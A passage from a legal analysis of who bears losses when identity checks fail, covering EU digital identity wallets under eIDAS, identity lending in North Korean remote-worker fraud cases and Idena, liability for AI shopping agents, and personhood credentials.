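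Trust service providers issue certificates for electronic signatures and attest to facts, such as a nursing qualification. A provider that passes an audit and gets its national supervisor's approval is "qualified", which gives its certificates more legal weight.

A relying party, such as a bank, a platform or a public office, must register in its home country, declare which data it wants, and may not ask users for anything else. If a marketplace hires a verification vendor to connect it to wallets, the vendor also counts as a relying party and may not store the content of transactions. Under that rule, the vendor that leaked Ana's passport scan would have held much less data that could leak.

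### A deadline that most states will miss

Every member state must provide a wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September. At the start of December, Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still developing the requirements for certifying wallets, so even countries that already provide one may have more to do.

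A citizen whose country misses the deadline will find it hard to claim compensation, because she would have to show a loss and the older ways of proving her identity still work.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed a wallet law on 15 October. Leisegang (2026), in *Schwuppdiwupp, die digitale Brieftasche kommt*, expected a cut-down version of the German app, called d-you, within weeks, while ntv's *Bundestag segnet Personalausweis fürs Smartphone ab* (2026) gave 2027 for its introduction. Both may be right if the full app follows a limited one. An app that cannot yet sign documents, for instance, does not meet the EU's definition of a wallet, so its first users might fall outside the EU's liability rules.

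Public offices that require electronic identification must accept wallets from every member state. Very large online platforms that require users to log in must also accept a wallet if the user wants to use one. By December 2027, banks, telecoms companies and other firms that must use strong authentication by law or contract will have to do the same, unless they are small. A bank will not be able to refuse a certified wallet because it distrusts the provider.

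### What Article 11 covers

Article 11 of eIDAS dates from 2014, when the regulation dealt with national identity schemes such as Estonia's. A state could notify its scheme to the Commission, and public offices in other states then had to accept it. The article makes three parties liable for harm they cause intentionally or negligently:

- the state, if it did not ensure, by the required procedures, that the identity data belonged to the right person, or did not keep an online check available to services in other countries;
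- the issuer, if it did not follow the required procedures for giving the card or app to that person;
- the operator of the online check, if the check did not work correctly.

Anyone who suffers damage can claim, not only the user or the relying party. But a state that followed the procedures and was still deceived by an excellent forgery is not liable. National law decides many of the details, including what counts as damage and who has to prove negligence (usually the victim).

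Article 11 applies only to cross-border transactions. That limit made sense in 2014, because the EU was regulating the use of one country's identity scheme in another. It suits wallets badly, since people will mostly use them in their own country. If a Finnish issuer carelessly gives a wallet to an impostor who then defrauds an Estonian bank and a Finnish bank, the Estonian bank may have a claim under Article 11, but the Finnish bank has no claim under that article.

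### Liability for duties that wallets do not have

The 2024 amendment added two provisions that are hard to reconcile. Article 5a(19) applies Article 11 to wallets with the necessary changes (*mutatis mutandis*), but "without prejudice to paragraph 22". Paragraph 22 exempts wallets, and the identity schemes behind them, from the requirements of Article 7. Yet Article 11 creates liability only for breaches of Article 7.

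On a literal reading, Article 11 creates no liability for wallets, because nobody can breach a duty they don't have and the words "without prejudice" give the exemption priority. Victims could rely only on national law. But paragraph 19 would then be pointless, and the EU Court of Justice generally avoids interpretations that leave a provision without effect.

Alternatively, the "necessary changes" consist of replacing each duty in Article 7 with the matching duty for wallets:

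| Duty under Article 7 | Matching duty for wallets |
|---|---|
| The state ensures that the identity data belong to the right person | The identity data uniquely represent the user and belong with that wallet (Article 5a(5)(f)) |
| The issuer gives the card or app to that person by the required procedures | The identity check meets the highest of the EU's three assurance levels (Article 5a(5)(d)) |
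| Services abroad can check the data online | The state offers free ways to check that a wallet is genuine and valid (Article 5a(8)) |

The rest of paragraph 22 supports this approach. It also exempts wallets from the articles on notification, security breaches and certification that apply to other identity schemes, and the amendment has a separate article for wallets on each of those subjects. The exemption therefore seems meant to avoid duplicate rules. There is no separate article on liability for wallets, which would explain why legislators borrowed Article 11. This is the more convincing interpretation, but courts have had little occasion to test it because so few wallets are in use.

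*Report on the Architecture of the EUDI-Wallet* (2024), written by the consultancy Defendo IT for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, takes a third position. Defendo IT argues that Article 11 makes a state liable for its identity scheme and for online authentication, but not for obligations that come from providing a wallet. On this view, national law governs the wallet provider's liability, and the firm found "no obvious liability gaps". The argument assumes that Article 7 still binds the state when its identity scheme supports a wallet, but paragraph 22 appears to rule that out.

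Suppose a Portuguese bank lends €20,000 to someone who identified himself with a German wallet in another person's name. If wallet duties replace those in Article 7, the bank can sue the German issuer under Article 11, provided it can show negligence. If Article 11 does not cover wallets, the bank has to work out which country's law applies and then find a claim in that law. On the consultants' view, the bank could sue the German state over the identity data, but would need national law for any claim against the company that provides the app.

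Each state must also tell the Commission which liability regime applies to its wallet provider. This is weak evidence that the EU expected national regimes to differ, because states had to report the same thing about their older schemes, to which Article 11 certainly applied.

### Germany leaves it to ordinary law

National legislators could settle the question for their own wallets, but the German government's bill of July 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Digitale Identitätengesetz* (2026), did not. Its 24 sections on the wallet assign tasks to ministries and agencies and contain no liability rule. The German private banks' association had listed clarity about liability for security and availability among its aims in an entry in the parliament's lobbying register, Bundesverband deutscher Banken's *Vorschläge und Verbesserungspotenziale zum Umsetzungsgesetz für die europäische EIDAS-Verordnung*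 (2026).

The bill may have made things worse for domestic victims. The EU article that obliges services to accept wallets has "cross-border" in its heading, so the bill expressly extended it to cases within Germany, but it did not do the same for Article 11. A German court could conclude from that omission that only ordinary German law applies when someone misuses a German wallet at a German bank.

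How well that law protects victims depends on their relationship with the provider. A user who has a contract with a private wallet company is in a good position, because a company that breaks a contract must show that it was not at fault. If a public office made the mistake, the state is liable for an official's breach of a duty owed to the victim. But if the official was only negligent, the state can refuse to pay when the victim can get compensation from someone else.

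Outsiders have the weakest position. Germany's general negligence rule covers harm to health and property, among other things, but not purely financial loss. An outsider who has lost only money would have to show that the provider broke a law intended to protect people like them, and it is unclear whether the wallet provisions of eIDAS are such a law.

A claimant who wins may still get nothing if the defendant can't pay. Under eIDAS, qualified trust service providers must have enough money or insurance to cover claims. The 2024 amendment applies several of their other duties to wallet providers, such as employing competent staff and using secure systems, but not this one. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's regional governments, asked for guarantees from private companies whose wallets the state recognises, but it was worried about a company suddenly closing its wallet, not about compensation.

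### Stricter rules for trust services

Article 13, on trust service providers, is much clearer. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails in its duties under eIDAS must compensate anyone it harms, whether or not the case crosses a border. Compensation covers non-financial harm as well as lost money. The victim has to prove fault if the provider is not qualified, but the law presumes that a qualified provider is at fault unless it proves that it acted neither intentionally nor negligently.

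Suppose a hospital hires a man because his wallet contains a false attestation that he is a nurse. If a qualified company issued the attestation, the hospital does not have to prove that the company was careless. If the attestation is accurate but an issuer gave the wallet to an impostor, the hospital would normally have to prove the issuer's negligence, and it could use Article 11 only in a cross-border case. The hospital has a weaker claim in the second case, even though a mistake about someone's identity can do more damage than a mistake about a diploma.

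Trust service providers can limit their liability by announcing restrictions in advance, as long as outsiders can recognise them. For example, a signature certificate might state that it is valid only for contracts up to €10,000. A company that accepts it for a €200,000 contract cannot claim from the provider for losses caused by exceeding the limit.

An impostor who controls Ben's wallet can also use it to obtain genuine certificates. Article 24 allows a qualified provider to identify a new customer by his wallet, and every wallet must offer individuals free qualified electronic signatures, the strongest legal kind. The impostor could therefore sign contracts as Ben. The provider that issued the signature certificate could probably rebut the presumption of fault, because it identified its customer by a method the law permits. A victim would have to claim against the issuer of the identity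 data instead.

Article 16 leaves penalties to the member states, but the maximum fine they set for a company that provides trust services must be at least €5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company has a turnover of €2 billion, national law must allow fines of up to at least €20 million. The German federal government used the same €5 million and 1% figures in its bill.

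No such minimum applies to wallet providers and relying parties. Their penalties need only be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the German bill's sections on the wallet contain no fines. Where a state runs its own wallet, a fine would only transfer money between public bodies.

### Can a bank recover its loss from the wallet provider?

Article 5b(9) makes relying parties responsible for authenticating and validating the data they request. A bank, for example, has to check that the issuer signed the data, that the wallet is genuine and that nobody has revoked it. If it skips these steps and trusts a revoked wallet, it can hardly blame the provider. But even a bank that does everything correctly gets no protection, because eIDAS has no equivalent of the American rule for banks that rely on another regulated firm's check.

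This matters most for payments. Suppose a thief gains control of a customer's wallet and uses it to approve a €3,000 transfer. Her bank normally has to refund her, no matter who was at fault, because she did not authorise the payment. PayTechLaw's *EUDI-Wallet*, which summarises an interview with Peter Frey, a payment lawyer at the firm Annerton, reports that neither eIDAS nor the EU's payment rules give the bank a clear legal basis to recover the money from the wallet provider. The drafts of the new payment rules did not supply one, and the bank usually has no contract with the provider.

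A bank that buys a login system can inspect it, negotiate liability with the vendor, and change vendors if the system performs badly. It can do none of this with wallets, because it must accept any certified wallet a customer wants to use. PayTechLaw's *The German Digital Identities Act (DIdG)* makes the same criticism of the German bill. Contracts could in principle fill the gap, but not for a company legally required to accept wallets from providers it has no contract with.

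Frey and the consultants who wrote for the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband disagree partly because they asked different questions. The consultants asked whether consumers would have someone to claim from, and the customer in the example does, because her bank refunds her. Frey asked who bears the loss after that. The consultants relied on general German law to cover whatever eIDAS leaves out, but Frey has the better argument on this point, because that law offers little to a bank that has lost only money and has no contract.

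He proposes copying the EU's rule for payment initiation services, companies that start a transfer from a customer's bank account at her request, for example to pay an online shop. If she did not authorise the payment, her bank refunds her first. The payment initiation company must then compensate the bank immediately if it is liable, and must prove that nothing went wrong on its side. Under a similar rule for wallets, the provider would owe the bank €3,000 unless it could show that the wallet had worked properly.

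The main difficulty is that wallets are free for individuals, so a private provider may earn very little from each user. Few companies would offer wallets if they had to cover fraudulent payments of any size. Limiting liability per payment would make the risk easier to insure.

Fees could help too. The consultants thought the most feasible way to finance private wallets might be to charge relying parties for each query. A bank that pays a fee has a contract, which can also specify who bears which losses. However, a bank that must accept the wallet has little bargaining power, which is also why the consultants wanted regulators to standardise prices.

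### Suspending a wallet

If a security breach makes a state's wallets unreliable, Article 5e requires the state to suspend them without undue delay and to inform users, relying parties and the Commission. The state must withdraw the wallets if the breach is severe enough, or if it has not fixed the problem within three months of the suspension. Under the German government's bill, the federal cybersecurity office would take these decisions.

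In 2017, Estonia left weak keys in use for two months while it prepared a repair. It would now have to justify that delay. The three-month limit also gives a state that expects a slow repair a reason to suspend late, because the period starts with the suspension.

Article 5e does not provide for compensation. A company that can't sign up customers with the wallet for a month bears the loss unless it can recover it under national law. Users should lose less, because they must still be able to identify themselves in other ways.

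A person defrauded through a wallet that the state should already have suspended has a stronger claim, but not under Article 11, which does not cover late suspension even if wallet duties replace those in Article 7. The victim could instead rely on *Francovich* (1991), in which the EU Court of Justice held that a state must compensate people harmed by its breaches of EU law. The court later specified that the breach must be sufficiently serious and must have directly caused the loss, and that the rule breached must be intended to give individuals rights. Ignoring a proven flaw for months might well be serious enough, but a few days' hesitation over a disputed one probably would not be.

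### The right to use a pseudonym

A wallet user who does not want to reveal who she is can create pseudonyms, which the app stores in encrypted form on her phone. Relying parties must accept a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires them to identify her. A bank can insist on her name, but a forum or dating site that accepts wallets cannot. Unless she agrees, no one, including the issuer of an attestation, may obtain data that would let them track how she uses it.

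This brings the wallet close to a personhood credential, with the advantage that many services have to accept it. But eIDAS does not require a limit of one pseudonym per person on each service, so a service cannot assume that two pseudonyms belong to two people. A state may also recognise several wallets, and one person might use more than one. A service that wants to stop people opening many accounts would need an extra safeguard.

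The wallet's privacy also depends on technology that was unfinished when legislators wrote the rules. eIDAS requires wallets to "enable" techniques that prevent services from linking a user's activities when those services don't need to identify her. In 2024, the consultants concluded that the technical specification fell short on privacy and security and needed a major revision.

As with a personhood credential, a person defrauded by someone using a pseudonym does not know whom to sue, and has to hope that the police can trace the phone or the money.

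The duty to accept pseudonyms could surprise online marketplaces. EU law requires them to collect the names of business sellers, and a 2021 directive on tax reporting extends this to private sellers who make at least 30 sales or take in more than €2,000 a year. If a private seller below those limits signs in with a wallet, the marketplace apparently cannot demand a name, even so that buyers know who they are dealing with, because the duty to accept pseudonyms has an exception only for identification that the law requires.

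### A wallet in Ben's name

Suppose the fraudster who cheated Ana had used a wallet containing Ben's identity instead of an artificial face. Getting an issuer to give him that wallet would be much harder than fooling the marketplace's vendor. Under the German bill, the issuer has to check that the applicant's identity card is genuine and that the applicant is its holder, then read the data from the card's chip. A scan of Ben's passport would not be enough, so the fraud would probably depend on a stolen card or a serious mistake by the issuer.

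The bank would have received valid data in Ben's name and checked them as Article 5b(9) requires. The marketplace might have received only a pseudonym when the seller signed up. Ana's claims against both would be weaker than before, because each had relied on an identity check at the highest official level. The wallet provider could also point out that its app had worked correctly. Ana would be left with possible claims against the issuer and the state responsible for it.

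Whether Ana can use Article 11 depends on which countries the parties are in. If the wallet was German and the bank Austrian, opening the account was a cross-border transaction. Ana could argue that the article protects anyone who suffers damage, that the issuer was negligent, and that without its mistake there would have been no account to receive her €8,000. The issuer would reply that wallets are exempt from Article 7, and that her purchase was a separate transaction. She would have a reasonable case but no precedent to rely on.

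If everything happened in Germany, she would probably have to rely on the state's liability for its officials. She would need to persuade a court that issuers check identities partly to protect strangers who may later send money to the wrong person. If the official had only been negligent, the state could also tell her to seek compensation from the marketplace and the banks first.

If one of the banks had to refund her, it would face the same questions, but it would have the records of how the wallet was used. An Austrian bank could try a claim against the German issuer under Article 11, while a German bank would have to rely on German law.

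Ben has a better claim than Ana. The issuer gave his personal data to a stranger, so he can seek compensation under the GDPR, which does not require a cross-border transaction. He is not liable for what the impostor did either. The consultants found that a user's liability comes mainly from the wallet contract, and Ben never signed one.

The impostor may have signed contracts that look as binding as ones Ben signed by hand. Ben can ask the state to revoke the wallet as compromised, but he will struggle to find out where the impostor has used it. The wallet logs its transactions for its user, but that log is on the impostor's phone. The provider is not allowed to collect information about the wallet's use that it doesn't need to run the service, so it probably can't give Ben a list of transactions. He may learn of each account or contract only when somebody demands payment.

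## People who lend their identity, and people whose identity is taken

An impostor who wants a wallet in Ben's name has to steal a card or deceive an issuer. It may be easier to pay Ben to pass the checks himself. Identity lending like this defeats even a perfect check, and if neither the vendor nor the relying party made a mistake, the user may have to bear the loss.

### Remote jobs under American names

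Thousands of North Korean IT workers hold remote jobs abroad and earn money for a government that sanctions have cut off from most trade. To get American jobs, they need a helper in the United States. Christina Chapman of Arizona was one for three years, until October 2023. Companies sent the new hires' laptops to her home, where she kept them running so that the workers could log in from abroad and appear to be in the United States.

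In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) lists 309 defrauded businesses in the US and two abroad, 68 stolen identities and more than $17 million in proceeds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme*, from February 2025, gave more than 70 stolen identities. Chapman had to forfeit $284,555.92 meant for the North Koreans and pay another $176,850, the amount she had charged them. Together that is less than 3% of what the scheme earned.

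The employers got some software work for their wages, but they had let strangers into their systems. Prosecutors said that this forced them into costly security reviews and that some had lost data, Gerut (2025) reports in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*. The official announcement of the sentence lists no compensation for the employers.

Compensation in similar cases was a small fraction of the losses. Kejia Wang supervised several people who hosted laptops in a scheme that cost companies at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other damage. The court ordered Wang to pay $29,236.03 in restitution (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*). Matthew Knoot, who hosted laptops in Nashville, has to pay employers $15,100 towards costs of more than $500,000 (U.S.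 Department of Justice, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*).

One likely reason is *Lagos v. United States* (2018). The Supreme Court held that the main federal restitution statute covers a victim's costs of taking part in a government investigation, but not the costs of the victim's own private investigation. A company that hires consultants to find out what a false employee looked at may have to pay them itself. It can still sue the facilitator, but facilitators will rarely have half a million dollars to pay a judgment.

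The workers' wages went onto the tax records of the people whose names Chapman used, so those people appeared to owe tax on money they had never received. One person could not get unemployment benefits because somebody was working under their Social Security number. US law allows a judge to make an identity thief pay victims for the time they reasonably spend repairing the damage, but the announcement of Chapman's sentence mentions no such payment.

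### Lending one's own name

Unlike Chapman's victims, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland agreed to let someone else use his identity. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, he interviewed online with the head of a Virginia technology company in March 2023, showed his own driving licence and US passport, and got the job. A man in China, probably a North Korean, then used Vong's login to do the work, which was on a contract for the US aviation regulator. At least 13 companies paid more than $970,000 for work they thought Vong was doing. He was sentenced to 15 months in prison in December 2025.

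Vong's face and passport were real, so deepfake detection would not have caught him, but a few questions about programming might have, since he had no experience as a developer.

Three other men let foreign workers use their names to get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. The orders against them in March 2026 far exceeded what they had earned:

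| Lender | Earned at least | Must forfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Audricus Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 |
| Jason Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 |
| Alexander Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 |

The three orders total about $1.28 million, the same amount the employers paid in salaries. Those salaries went into bank accounts in the lenders' names, which probably explains why the court made the men liable for the full amount and not just their fees. Phagnasay may owe nearly 200 times what he made. The employers can only ask the government for a share of the forfeited money.

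### Idena: many humans, few controllers

Idena, a blockchain (a ledger that its users' computers maintain jointly), began in 2019 as a proof of personhood. Its goal was for each person to have one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Every one to three weeks, all users had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. Bots could not solve the puzzles then, and hardly anyone could solve enough for two accounts.

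In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied Idena up to May 2022. The puzzles kept out the bots, but many accounts were sending their rewards to the same wallets. In March 2021 Idena let accounts join pools openly, which made the groups visible. The researchers examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operator held the members' secret keys, such as accounts that joined or closed at the same instant, or members who handed over money they had earned before joining. All 31 pools showed such signs. When the researchers counted pools that sent money to each other as one, 23 controllers remained.

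By May 2022 the 23 controlled at least 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled 19% of accounts. The number of accounts had peaked at 15,778 the month before.

An account typically earned $2 to $14 per session, for about half an hour's work. The researchers put the median hourly wage in Russia at $2.18, so an operator who paid that rate could keep almost $13 of a $14 reward.

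The numbers on control are firmer than the conclusion that most participants were "puppets". Control of a key doesn't prove its owner was deceived, because someone might reasonably hand it to a friend who runs the software. The researchers inferred exploitation from the lack of complaints or advertising in the pools, and because operators who controlled about 14% of accounts admitted paying people. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens, but they had little reason to exaggerate a finding that embarrassed the project. The 40% may well be too low, because the researchers did not examine 84 smaller pools that held another 21.5% of accounts.

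Idena made it hard to sell an account outright by locking up a fifth of each user's rewards, which a seller could withdraw after the sale, destroying the account. Operators rented people instead, whereas traders have reportedly sold World IDs outright. Rented people are difficult defendants because some may not have known that their account had a key, and a video from one Egyptian operator shows children taking part. If the law held each verified human responsible for their account, claims would reach these people before they reached the operators.

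### What a lender owes

Criminal liability depends mainly on what the lender knew and what the borrower did. Chapman told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved, but that was not a defense because the fraud consisted of deceiving the employers about who was working for them.

People who lend their identity often provide a bank account too, which makes them money mules, people who let criminals receive or move money through their accounts. EU law requires member states to punish those who knew that the money came from crime, and allows them to punish those who suspected it or should have known. Germany punishes people who were reckless in failing to notice. In the UK, suspicion is enough, and the maximum sentence for money laundering is 14 years. American prosecutors generally have to prove knowledge, though deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowledge. British banks can also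 list a mule in a shared fraud database for up to six years, which makes it hard for that person to open another account.

A victim can also sue a mule. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a woman liable to a customer of a sham online shop whose goods never arrived. She had let a stranger use her account for the shop in return for a monthly fee, and the court found that she had been reckless about money laundering.

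Under German law, careless account owners may be liable for some wrongs that others commit through their accounts, but carelessness alone does not make them parties to contracts made that way. In 2009 the same court ruled against an eBay user whose wife had found his password and offered a necklace that allegedly infringed Cartier's rights. The court held him responsible as if he had listed it himself, because he had not kept the password safe. But in 2011 it refused to bind a woman to a sale that her partner had made through her eBay account without permission.

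Payment law gives less protection to someone who hands over access on purpose. Under the American rules on debit cards and payment apps, a customer who gives another person her card or login is normally liable for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop them.

Suppose Ben had opened the account himself and sold access to it for €300. In Germany, Ana could probably recover her €8,000 from him if he had any money, and he would get no refund from his buyer. If he had only sent a passport scan to a supposed landlord, as victims in the ABN AMRO case did, he would owe her nothing, because sending a copy does not authorise anybody to open a bank account.

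### What an impersonated person can claim

A lender who demands money from Ben has to prove that he made the contract, and a selfie showing another man's face is weak evidence that he did. But debts in his name can still damage his credit record while he disputes them, and he has to deal separately with every company the impostor used.

Ben can have the bank's records corrected under the GDPR and complain to the regulator for free. Unlike Ana, he may also have a claim for compensation, because the bank recorded false information about him and the GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. The bank would answer that it took those steps by running a competent check. That defence becomes much weaker if the bank keeps sending Ben demands after he has reported the fraud.

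Awards are modest. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice left in place an award of €500 to a woman whose phone company had wrongly reported a disputed debt to a credit agency. Ben could also recover his actual losses, such as a lawyer's fees or the extra cost of a more expensive mortgage, if he can trace them to the false record.

American victims can limit the damage faster, but their legal claims are weaker. A credit bureau must block false entries within four business days of an identity theft report, and anyone can freeze their credit file for free. It is harder to sue the company that accepted the impostor, because few state courts recognise a duty of care to the victim. Victims may also have to correct their tax records. Knoot's conspirators were paid more than $250,000 in wages, most or all of it reported in the name of one man, "Andrew M.", who then had to show the authorities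 that he had never earned it.

### The UK employer's defence

British law protects an employer that was fooled into hiring someone without permission to work, provided it carried out the prescribed check. Otherwise it can face a penalty of up to £45,000 per worker, or £60,000 for a repeat breach, according to DavidsonMorris' *Right to Work Checks*. The law calls this protection a statutory excuse, and an employer that has it pays nothing, as the Home Office's *Employer's guide to right to work checks* (2025) explains. To carry out the check, the employer can inspect original documents, use a government website or, for British and Irish passports, hire a registered verification vendor. It loses the protection if it knew that the worker had no right to work.

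This is a reliance rule, and for a long time a single check at the start was enough to satisfy it. People who lent their identity could exploit that. For example, food couriers' contracts often let them send a substitute, and some couriers rented their accounts to people the platform had never checked.

Since 1 October 2026, the rules have extended beyond traditional employment (Lewis Silkin's *Preventing illegal working and right to work checks* (2026)) to freelancers and to online services that match workers with customers. Under the UK Government's *The Immigration (Restrictions on Employment and Residential Accommodation)* (2026), a company that allows substitutes must check each one before they start work and maintain systems that "ensure" that the person working is the person it checked. A platform with 100 unchecked illegal workers on rented accounts could owe up to £4.5 million for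 a first breach.

The word "ensure" sets a standard that is hard to meet, because no system can rule out lending completely. Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules Part 2* (2026) describes the excuse as an evidence-based defence, available only to a business that can show its controls operated in practice. The new article covers anyone who employs an individual, although its heading suggests that it concerns only the extended liability. An ordinary company with remote staff may therefore need to recheck them too.

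If a vendor uses face recognition, the employer must keep the face images until at least two years after the job ends, which puts workers' privacy at risk. A courier platform with high turnover will soon hold face images of far more people than work for it. Attackers found a similar store of images at Discord.

The excuse also protects an employer only from the state's penalty. If a British company hired somebody like Vong and its source code was stolen, a perfect record of his passport would not help the company recover it.

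### When the borrower is an AI agent

A verified person may also hand her account to an AI agent, software that browses, orders and pays on her behalf. This can be lawful, and liability then depends on whether the agent's acts count as hers.

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe money or be sued. Agency law in the strict sense covers one person acting for another and therefore doesn't fit, so courts usually treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. Nearly every American state has adopted a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares.

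Whether a user is bound by her agent's purchase can depend on whether the seller could see her instructions. Suppose Ana tells an agent to buy a bicycle for at most €500 and it agrees to pay €900. If the seller could see the limit, it cannot hold her to the higher price. If the seller saw only an agent with access to Ana's account and payment details, she probably has to pay the €900 and claim the extra €400 from the agent's developer, whose terms may exclude such claims. Proof that the agent acts for a verified human, such as the proof World offers, does not show the seller the limit.

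The law treats a mistake differently when it is so large that the other side must have noticed it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades because the programmer had not known about any mistake when writing the software. A seller who accepted an order after seeing that an agent had misread the price would have a weaker case for enforcing the sale.

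Lawmakers and courts have begun to address AI agents, but the rules are still incomplete. Since January 2026 a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took care or that something else caused the loss. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco barred the AI company Perplexity from sending its shopping agent into customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had consented, but Amazon had not. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If the judge's reasoning prevails, a user will need the platform's permission to lend her account to an AI agent.

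The EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Its new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They compensate for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover Ana's extra €400.

Joe Andrieu, who works on digital identity, thinks checks for humanity address the wrong question. A colleague on a mailing list of W3C, the body that develops web standards, wanted proof of whether he was dealing with a human or an AI, and of whose interests it represented. Andrieu (2024) reduced both questions to one: "Who is legally liable for the actions of the other party in the interaction?" Nobody asks whether a person or a browser sent an order, because everyone accepts that the person answers for what the browser does. He also argued that remote checks cannot defeat a willing accomplice, who can relay every challenge to someone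 else. He wants the other party to sign a cryptographic statement accepting legal responsibility.

Vong's case supports his argument about the accomplice. A signed statement would also have helped Ana more than a "verified person" badge, unless it was signed with Ben's stolen identity. But the proposal assumes that the responsible person can pay. If Phagnasay had truthfully signed such a statement, an employer with a six-figure loss would have had a claim against him but might have recovered little, since he earned only $3,450.

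Sometimes it also matters whether a human is there. In the same discussion, Daniel Hardman imagined a therapist who goes on holiday and leaves an AI to counsel patients without telling them. The therapist would remain liable, but the patients would still have been deceived. Accountability also doesn't show that each participant is a different person. In an online vote, one person who openly takes responsibility for a thousand agents still has a thousand votes unless the system counts people rather than agents.

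## Personhood credentials and the options for assigning liability

A service has to count people to stop one person from casting a thousand votes through a thousand agents. A personhood credential lets it count them without learning their names. In their 2024 proposal, Adler and colleagues also considered how such a system might fail. Their remedies prevent or limit damage, but none compensates victims.

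### What the 2024 proposal does about failure

An issuer may exploit a weakness in its own system to create false credentials. An honest issuer may also become less trustworthy as its staff change. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source software and keeping as little information about users as possible. But audits in Estonia failed for five years to detect that the card maker was generating keys outside the chip.

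A dishonest service could tell users that it needs a photo of their passport to renew their credential, then keep the photo. Adler and colleagues suggest that a standard renewal procedure across services might make this deception harder. Existing law handles this failure better than most others, since European users could claim compensation under the GDPR from a service they can identify.

Adler and colleagues expect scarcity to discourage theft and sale. Someone who can get only one credential from an issuer gives up a lot by selling it, so buyers should have to pay more. Idena also allowed one account per person, yet 23 operators controlled at least 40% of its accounts. Those accounts, however, had little use beyond their rewards. A credential that opens a dating site, a forum and a marketplace should cost more to rent, though people who don't use those services may still sell theirs cheaply.

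Lost credentials are hard to replace if the issuer keeps no link between a person and her credential, because it can't tell which one to cancel when she loses her phone. Adler and colleagues mention back-up codes, security questions and hardware tokens as possible solutions. Replacement must not be too easy either, because someone who falsely reports a loss would end up with two working credentials.

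They do not say who compensates a victim in any of these cases. Their appendix on running several issuers side by side covers how many credentials a person should be able to hold and which issuers a service should accept. They list how credentials relate to identity theft law as an open question. In a footnote, they acknowledge that someone harmed by an AI agent cannot learn whom to sue from a credential alone.

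### One valid proof, four possible causes

Suppose Ana's marketplace accepts personhood credentials from a tax office, and her seller turns out to be a fraudster. The marketplace has a valid proof and a pseudonym. At least four things could have happened:

- the tax office gave the credential to an impostor;
- a thief took over an honest holder's phone;
- the holder sold or lent the credential;
- someone stole the tax office's secret key and made a credential for nobody.

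Fraud with a personhood credential leaves the same record whether the tax office enrolled an impostor, the tax office failed to protect its key, the holder sold the credential, or a thief outwitted a careful holder. The tax office ought to pay in the first two cases, and the holder in the third. In the fourth, perhaps only the thief should pay. But the credential is unlinkable, which stops anyone from tracking honest users and also stops the tax office from finding out who this person was, how it checked them, and whose mistake let the fraudster in.

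After the Discord breach, EU law could require the company to prove that its security was adequate, which made up for the victims' lack of evidence. That works when the company has the evidence. In Ana's case nobody has it, so whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. If Ana has to show that the tax office enrolled the seller carelessly, she gets nothing. If the tax office has to show that it enrolled this person properly, it will also pay for credentials that holders sold without its knowledge. A court could accept general evidence about the office's procedures, but then Ana would bear the loss whenever those procedures looked sound.

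*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a design based on the EU's digital wallets. A user shows her wallet to an issuer, which signs a fixed number of tokens for her. Her browser then uses one token each time it opens a session on a participating site. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so even if it and the site pool their records, they can match a token to a user only by guessing from the times when tokens were issued and used.

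The site does see which issuer signed each token, so it can look for patterns. If an issuer supplies a tenth of a site's visitors but half of those the site removes, the site has good reason to stop accepting that issuer's tokens. Ana still can't learn anything about one particular token from this pattern. Blaming the issuer could also be a mistake, because the current wallet specification lets users delete a pseudonym and create another, so one person could collect more tokens than an honest issuer meant to give her.

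American courts have occasionally divided liability among defendants when the cause of a harm could not be traced to one of them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she could not tell which of them had made the pills. Each manufacturer's liability depended on its share of the market. A court could similarly make an issuer pay 30% of every loss if audits suggested that careless enrolment caused 30% of false accounts. But many states reject this rule even for drugs that caused cancer, so a court is unlikely to extend it to money lost in a purchase.

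### Bans, expiry and lifting anonymity

Bans are the simplest partial answer, though they don't get Ana's money back. A marketplace that accepts personhood credentials can ban the seller's pseudonym. Porcelli's tokens carry no pseudonym, which gives visitors more privacy but makes bans weaker, because a site can only end the session and the visitor loses one token.

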